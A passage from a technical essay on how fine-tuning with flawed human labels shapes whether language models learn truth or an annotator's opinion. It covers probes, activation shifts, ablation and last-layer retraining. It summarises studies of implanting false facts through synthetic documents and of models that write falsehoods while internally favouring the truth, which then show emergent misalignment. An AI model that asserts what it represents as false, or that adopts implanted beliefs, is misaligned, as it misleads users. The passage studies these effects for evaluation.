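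Liu and colleagues, who studied supervisors with unbalanced training data, point out that a student can train to the end without fitting the supervisor's noise if its relevant features occupy only a few dimensions. If the features are concentrated in those dimensions but extend weakly into many others, the student needs early stopping or an explicit penalty on large weights. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that a student can beat its supervisor even with the same capacity, the same training rule and training to full convergence. However, collecting more weak labels does not always help, even in theory. In one of the settings the paper analyses, the student beats its supervisor only if the number of weak labels falls within a bounded range. In another, the student must exceed a certain size, and more labels then help.

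Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, relate the student's gain to its misfit, or how far its answers depart from the supervisor's. They find that a gain is more likely when the student approximates a kind of average supervisor. Like a majority vote among annotators, averaging removes only the errors that supervisors don't share. Xu, Yao and colleagues also suggest that making the student's answers more decisive can help, in line with the confidence loss that strengthened the student's own verdicts.

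Caution is needed in applying these theories to truth and harm, mainly because human labellers err differently from the theories' supervisors. Those supervisors are usually wrong because they are too small, or because they saw too little data or unbalanced data. Human labellers make some similar errors, through slips and gaps in their knowledge, but they also share convictions that a strong model's training data discusses at length. The theories agree that errors along a student's salient directions are the dangerous ones, and popular misconceptions probably lie there more often than a small network's errors do.

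### Predicting accuracy from probes

Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, used probes to predict how accurate 25 language models would be after fine-tuning on six standard language tasks. They probed all 12 layers of each model for seven grammatical and semantic properties, such as the tense of a sentence. Using only three probe results reduced the prediction error by about 40 to 80% compared with using random numbers. The probes took about two hours of computing, compared with 30 for fine-tuning.

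The figure is probably too favourable. Zhu and colleagues chose three of 84 probe results for each task by trying all 95,284 combinations, and with only 25 models to predict, some combinations will do well by chance. Most of the 25 were also damaged copies of five original models.

More importantly, they predicted how accurate a model would be, not which feature it would use. In the annotator example, a truth probe could score perfectly without helping to predict whether fine-tuning on her labels will teach the model truth or opinion. Predicting that requires results for both features and for the labels themselves.

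### Making a forecast for truth or harm

To forecast which feature fine-tuning will follow, a researcher first labels a sample by each candidate feature, including some cases where the candidates disagree and she has correct answers. She then measures how well the candidates match the weak labels and each other, and estimates each feature's scale from the activations. Averaging over every combination of two features' values, as Lu did with correctness and self-judgement, keeps one feature from inflating the estimate of the other. Finally, she solves the equations to see which feature leads and when the lead changes.

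Harmful requests are rare, so for harm labels the equations use covariance instead of correlation. Covariance measures how far two features vary together, and it is small when either one is rare. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 requests are harmful and 300 contain an alarming word, 80 of them harmful. Harm and alarming words then match on 97.6% of requests, even though 220 of the 300 requests with such a word are harmless. If a hurried labeller marks exactly the requests with alarming words, the covariance with her labels is 0.116 for the words and 0.031 for harm. Harm would need almost twice the scale of the alarming words for the model to learn it faster even at the start. Because the words fit her labels perfectly, the model eventually follows them whatever the scales are.

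Any such forecast can miss a feature that nobody listed, or one that becomes important late. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) tested a measure of availability on the bird photographs with two shortcuts present, one that the network learned faster than the correct feature and one that it learned more slowly. The measure detected only the fast one. An annotator's opinion that overtakes truth halfway through training is a slow feature like the one the measure missed. The measure also gave a shortcut a higher score the more closely it matched the correct labels, so how easy a feature seems to learn depends partly on the data the researcher uses.

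## Checking which feature the trained model followed

A forecast can miss such a slow feature, so a developer still has to examine the finished model. The best evidence is how the model answers cases where the candidate features imply different labels. She can also measure how its activations changed, or repeat the training with one candidate removed, but those results are easier to misread.

### Scoring the answers on disputed cases

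Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model on the annotator's 1,600 labels. The developer then collects a second batch of statements in the same proportions, including 300 that the annotator gets wrong, and an expert supplies the correct answers. The statements have to be new because a model that had memorised the old labels would match the annotator's opinion on the old statements without having learned it. On the 300 statements that the annotator gets wrong, every answer that contradicts the truth matches the annotator's opinion.

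| Answers that match the truth | Answers that match her opinion | 95% confidence interval for agreement with truth | The same interval if the 300 mistakes come from 30 beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 (90%) | 30 | 86–93% | 74–97% |
| 150 (50%) | 150 | 44–56% | 33–67% |
| 30 (10%) | 270 | 7–14% | 3–26% |

The 95% confidence intervals use the Wilson formula and should contain the model's underlying rate in about 95% of samples. The third column assumes the 300 statements are independent, but someone who believes a myth gets every statement about it wrong. The last column assumes 30 mistaken beliefs with ten statements each, and a model that treats all ten alike, which leaves only 30 independent cases. Even then, the intervals for the 90% and 10% results don't overlap.

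At 90%, the model follows the truth or something that coincides with it on these statements. At 10%, it has learned her opinion or something closely related, such as what most people believe.

A result of 50% is harder to interpret. The model may be guessing, or it may follow the truth on some subjects and her opinion on others. It may also follow a third feature unrelated to both. If it gets nearly all of the 1,300 undisputed statements right, it isn't guessing in general. The developer can then reword each disputed statement and ask again. Guesses will change with the wording, but a split by subject will persist and show up when she groups the statements by topic. Training may also have stopped near the point where the model switches from following the truth to following her opinion. In that case, copies of the model saved earlier in training will agree with the truth more often.

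A high overall score can also leave open whether the model followed truth or a third candidate, probability. Suppose the model matches the truth on 270 of 300 statements, and the more probable answer is the true one on 240 of the 300. Only the other 60 statements distinguish the two features. If all 30 of the model's errors fall among those 60, it matches the truth on only half of them, with an interval of 38–62%, despite scoring 90% overall.

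The score also needs a baseline, because a model can share the annotator's mistakes without having copied them. The developer can fine-tune a second copy on correct labels, as Goel and colleagues did. If that copy gets 240 of the 300 statements right and the copy trained on the annotator's labels gets 180 right, her labels account for a net 60 of the latter's 120 errors. The other 60 may have happened only because the statements are hard.

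The form of the question can also change the result. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.6-27B on several sets of wrong answers to questions about maths, trivia, cooking and sports, ranging from slightly wrong to nonsensical. On new questions, each model wrote answers about as wrong as those in its training set. But when the same models chose between listed options, they still gave the true answer a higher probability. A developer who tested such a model only on multiple-choice questions would conclude that it follows the truth, even though it writes false answers to users.

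*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar gap after training on human ratings. The researchers measured how closely a model's claims depended on the facts it had seen, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The score fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after training, but the model's multiple-choice answers suggested it had not become more confused about the facts. The developer should therefore score the model in the format people will use, and treat results from other formats as extra information.

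### Measuring how the activations moved

The answers show which candidate best predicts the model's behaviour on the disputed cases, but not what training changed inside the model. To find out, a researcher fixes a direction for each candidate before training. After training, she runs the same statements through the original and trained models and projects both sets of activations onto those directions.

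Measuring how far fine-tuning moves a model's activations along a feature's direction has worked for character traits. According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2025) computed "persona vectors", directions that each represent a trait, and found that the shift along a vector correlated strongly with how much the model then showed the trait. Chen and colleagues also proposed projecting training data onto the vectors to spot suspicious data before training. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues projected their own models' activations on 50 neutral questions onto eight persona vectors. The activations moved most along the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism, and they moved further the more wrong the training answers were.

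Truth and opinion need a slightly different measurement. For truth, it is the gap between the average scores of true and false statements, which is proportional to the scale *a* in the earlier calculation. Training can also move all the activations towards "true", but this raises the scores of true and false statements alike, so it doesn't show which feature the model relies on. If the gap for truth shrinks during training and the corresponding gap for opinion grows, training has made opinion more salient.

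Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a gap of this kind on 12 news events about which the original model strongly favoured the true version. For each event, they trained a copy of the model to assert a false version. All the copies asserted it in their written answers, but they differed in how much higher a truth probe scored the true version than the false one. Copies with a larger remaining gap gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions more often, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The probe therefore distinguished between models that all asserted the false version they were trained on. However, this evidence comes from only 12 events and one main model, and one event, about Pluto, did not fit the trend.

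The way the training data presented the false claim also mattered. In one setup, the model that wrote the training answers was told to assert the claim and never admit that it was false. In the other, it was given a detailed description of a world where the claim was true. The second setup left most models with a gap below zero, meaning that the probe scored the false claim as truer, and it caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. The two sets of training data moved every trait by a similar amount, so persona vectors could not separate them.

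A direction fixed before training is useful only if it still measures the same thing afterwards, which it often does. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) trained truth probes on a base version of Mistral-7B and applied them to the version trained to follow instructions. On statements about cities, the old probe scored 95.8% and a new one 95.9%. On statements about inventors, the old probe scored 90.2% and the new one 87.9%. But training can also rotate a direction, as Sturgeon and colleagues saw after emergent misalignment. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a study in which reinforcement learning rotated a probe's direction, although a refitted probe was as accurate as before.

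A probe's reading may change after training because the model changed or because the probe no longer works. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to accept false facts that appear in a marked part of the prompt, and used a probe to measure how strongly the model's activations marked a fact as false. For false facts, the reading was 0.534 in the original model and 0.013 in the trained one, close to the 0.010 for true facts. Refitting the probe on each trained model gave the same results, which suggests that the probe was not at fault. A test that takes less compute is to apply the original probe to ordinary statements on topics outside the training data. If it no longer separates true statements from false ones, its readings on the disputed cases are uninformative.

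Fine-tuning also changes activations in ways unrelated to the labels. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained pairs of models on correct and on wrong answers using LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weights. In every pair, a probe could tell the two models' activations apart almost perfectly. But a probe could also detect LoRA training itself from the first layer, with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00, regardless of the training data. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the direction that had separated correct from wrong training performed near chance. A model trained on weak labels should therefore be compared with a copy trained the same way on correct labels, as well as with the original model.

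The measured shift also depends on which texts the researcher uses. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that fine-tuning moved activations roughly three to five times as far on prompts from the training domain as on neutral prompts. For the annotator's model, the researcher would therefore measure the shift on the disputed statements or similar ones.

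### Repeating the training without a suspected direction

Measuring activations can show that opinion became more salient, but not that the model's answers depend on it. A researcher can test this by training again while the model has no access to the suspected direction. If *u* is a unit vector along that direction and *m* the average activation, she replaces each activation *h* during training with

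*h − ((h − m)·u) u*

This removes all variation along *u*, so training can't use *u* to reduce the loss. After training, she stops making the replacement and scores the model on the disputed cases. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) call this concept ablation fine-tuning.

The two-candidate calculation from the previous section shows what to look for. If she removes opinion, the equation for truth reduces to

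*db_T/dt = 4(0.6 − b_T)*

and truth ends with a weight of 0.6. The probe then gives the true answer on all 300 disputed statements, and its agreement with the annotator's labels falls from 98% to 80%. If she removes truth instead, opinion still ends with a weight of 0.96, exactly as it does when she removes nothing. Only the removal of the feature that the probe ended up using changes the final answers.

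In a real model, her estimate of the direction will be slightly off. If it has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the real opinion direction, removing it leaves opinion at half its original scale. As in the forecast, this only delays when opinion overtakes truth. The removal can also damage the truth feature she wants to keep. If the removed direction has a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the truth direction, roughly as in the flag game, the truth direction becomes about a sixth shorter.

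A model may also produce the same behaviour in another way. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited models' weights along a chosen direction to change their behaviour. Further fine-tuning often restored the old behaviour, but it reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average and never more than 2%, so the old behaviour had returned through other changes. If a model still follows the annotator's opinion after a researcher has removed the opinion direction, the direction may have been irrelevant, or the model may have learned during training to get the same information from elsewhere.

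A change in the answers is more informative, provided that removing a random direction doesn't also produce it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) shows why such comparisons matter. Removing a set of directions that the researchers suspected of causing broad misbehaviour reduced that misbehaviour by 0.23, but it reduced a comparison behaviour by 0.46. The difference of −0.23 had a confidence interval from −0.84 to 0.35, so it was not clearly distinguishable from the −0.12 that came from removing random directions.

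Removal is much easier when testing what a probe reads, because the researcher can edit stored activations without retraining the model. Jayabahu used it to check whether probes in the flag game were reading the answer letter that the model was about to give. Jayabahu removed the direction that separates the two letters and refitted the probes. The Gemma probe's score stayed at 0.000 and a Llama probe's went from 0.998 to 0.997, so the upcoming letter did not explain the probes' results.

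### Why a truth probe fitted afterwards can mislead

A new truth probe, fitted to the trained model with correct labels, can score highly even if the model did not learn the truth. In the two-candidate calculation, the activations stay fixed, so such a probe would be right on all 1,600 statements even when the model's answers follow the annotator's opinion on every disputed one. The probe finds the truth because the researcher trained it with correct labels, which the model did not have.

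In real fine-tuning the activations do change, and truth can even become easier to decode while the answers continue to contain the labeller's errors. Burns and colleagues found this on a subset of their language tasks. They compared the following accuracies:

| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the original model, trained on correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tune on weak labels, then train a probe on correct labels | 78% |
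| Fine-tune on correct labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 60% of the gap between the first and third procedures. But the fine-tuned model's own answers were noticeably less accurate than the probe, which was trained on correct labels and reached 78%. A developer who reported 78% as the model's accuracy would be reporting the probe's accuracy instead. Burns and colleagues find the result hopeful because weak labels could first make the desired concept easier to decode, and a simpler method could then extract it.

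They compare this with the findings of Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Like Hermann and colleagues, Kirichenko and colleagues trained an image classifier on bird photographs, in this case of waterbirds and landbirds, where the background usually matched the type of bird. They reported the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background, and tested the same models on pictures of the birds on a plain grey background.

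| Training photographs with a matching background | Worst group, normal pictures | Worst group, plain grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The classifier trained only on birds whose background matched their label did far worse than chance on its worst group, but it recognised birds almost as well as the others when the background was removed. It had learned both features and gave the background too much weight. In a harder test, each picture had a simple digit in its top half and a more complex image in its bottom half. When the digit always matched the label in training, the network scored 0% on the worst group, yet a new probe could often still decode the complex image. The exception was the hardest version, where the complex images were photographs of cars and trucks.

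The activations can therefore contain both features, and the weights of the last layer determine which one the model follows. Kirichenko and colleagues repaired models by replacing the last layer with one trained on a small set in which cue and label were unrelated. For the bird photographs, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9%. They also tested BERT on a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or neutral, where mentions of particular social groups can mislead a classifier. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 55.6% to 70.1%, while average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that a popular training method designed to resist such cues owes most of its gains to better weighting in the last layer, and little to better features.

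This suggests that a few hundred disputed statements with their correct answers might be enough to repair the annotator's model. But Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it remains susceptible to misleading cues.

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022) showed in *Freeze then Train* that the method also depends on how noisy the labels are. They flipped some labels so that the true feature predicted them less reliably than the cue, as happens with weak labels. Training raised the accuracy of a new probe by up to 6.7 percentage points over a probe on the untrained model when the true feature was more reliable, and lowered it by up to 12 points when the cue was more reliable. On the bird photographs, where the background disagreed with 5% of the training labels,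 training did more harm than good once 6% of the labels were wrong about the bird.

In their mathematical model, a network gives the true feature a share of the weight equal to

*η_cue² / (η_true² + η_cue²)*

where *η* is the size of the noise between each feature and the label. If the noise in the true feature is twice as large, its share is 1/5. The annotator's labels fall on the harmful side, since they contradict the truth 20% of the time and her opinion only 2%. A new truth probe on her model could thus score lower than one on the original. Burns and colleagues saw the opposite with their weak supervisors, so a rise or fall in decodability can't reveal by itself which feature the answers follow. Ye and colleagues suggest protecting the true feature by freezing some of the model's most salient features before training. With 10% of the bird labels wrong, this raised accuracy on the worst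 group from 87.6% to 92.4%.

In language models too, a probe can decode information that the model's answers may not use. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested base versions of two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, on negated statements. Probes decoded the truth of every statement, but OLMo 2's answers used it only weakly, and Apertus's answers tended to rate false statements as truer than true ones. Fine-tuning corrected the answers of both models while the probes' scores stayed at their maximum, so the probes alone would not have shown the change.

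### What truth probes read after training on false facts

All of this assumes that the activations still encode the truth after training, but training can also change what a model represents as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Their most effective method was to fine-tune the model on 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that another model had written as if the false fact were established, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then trained truth probes on general-knowledge questions and applied them to the implanted facts. For most facts, the probes classified the false version as true and the correct one as false. The exceptions were mainly blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

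The probes gave similar readings when the researchers stated the false fact in a persuasive prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on it. But the prompted models often gave up the claim when another model argued against it, while the fine-tuned models mostly defended it. A truth probe reading alone therefore doesn't show whether a model will defend a claim.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues also implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes to separate true from false, testing each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes correctly classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but failed on the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. However, a probe that separates implanted falsehoods from true statements doesn't prove that the model treats them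 as false. When the researchers broke one such probe down into interpretable features, some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a text is. The documents they had used for training contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have relied on that difference.

If a truth probe rates the annotator's mistaken beliefs as true in her model, training may have strengthened a separate opinion feature that the probe partly reads, or it may have changed what the model represents as true about lightning and bananas. A new last layer trained on correct answers could recover the truth in the first case, but there would be less to recover in the second. The results of Slocum and colleagues suggest that plausible mistakes are the easiest to implant, and popular misconceptions are plausible. However, a list of true/false labels resembles the bare assertions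 of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues more than a coherent story, and after bare assertions the true version more often survived in the activations.
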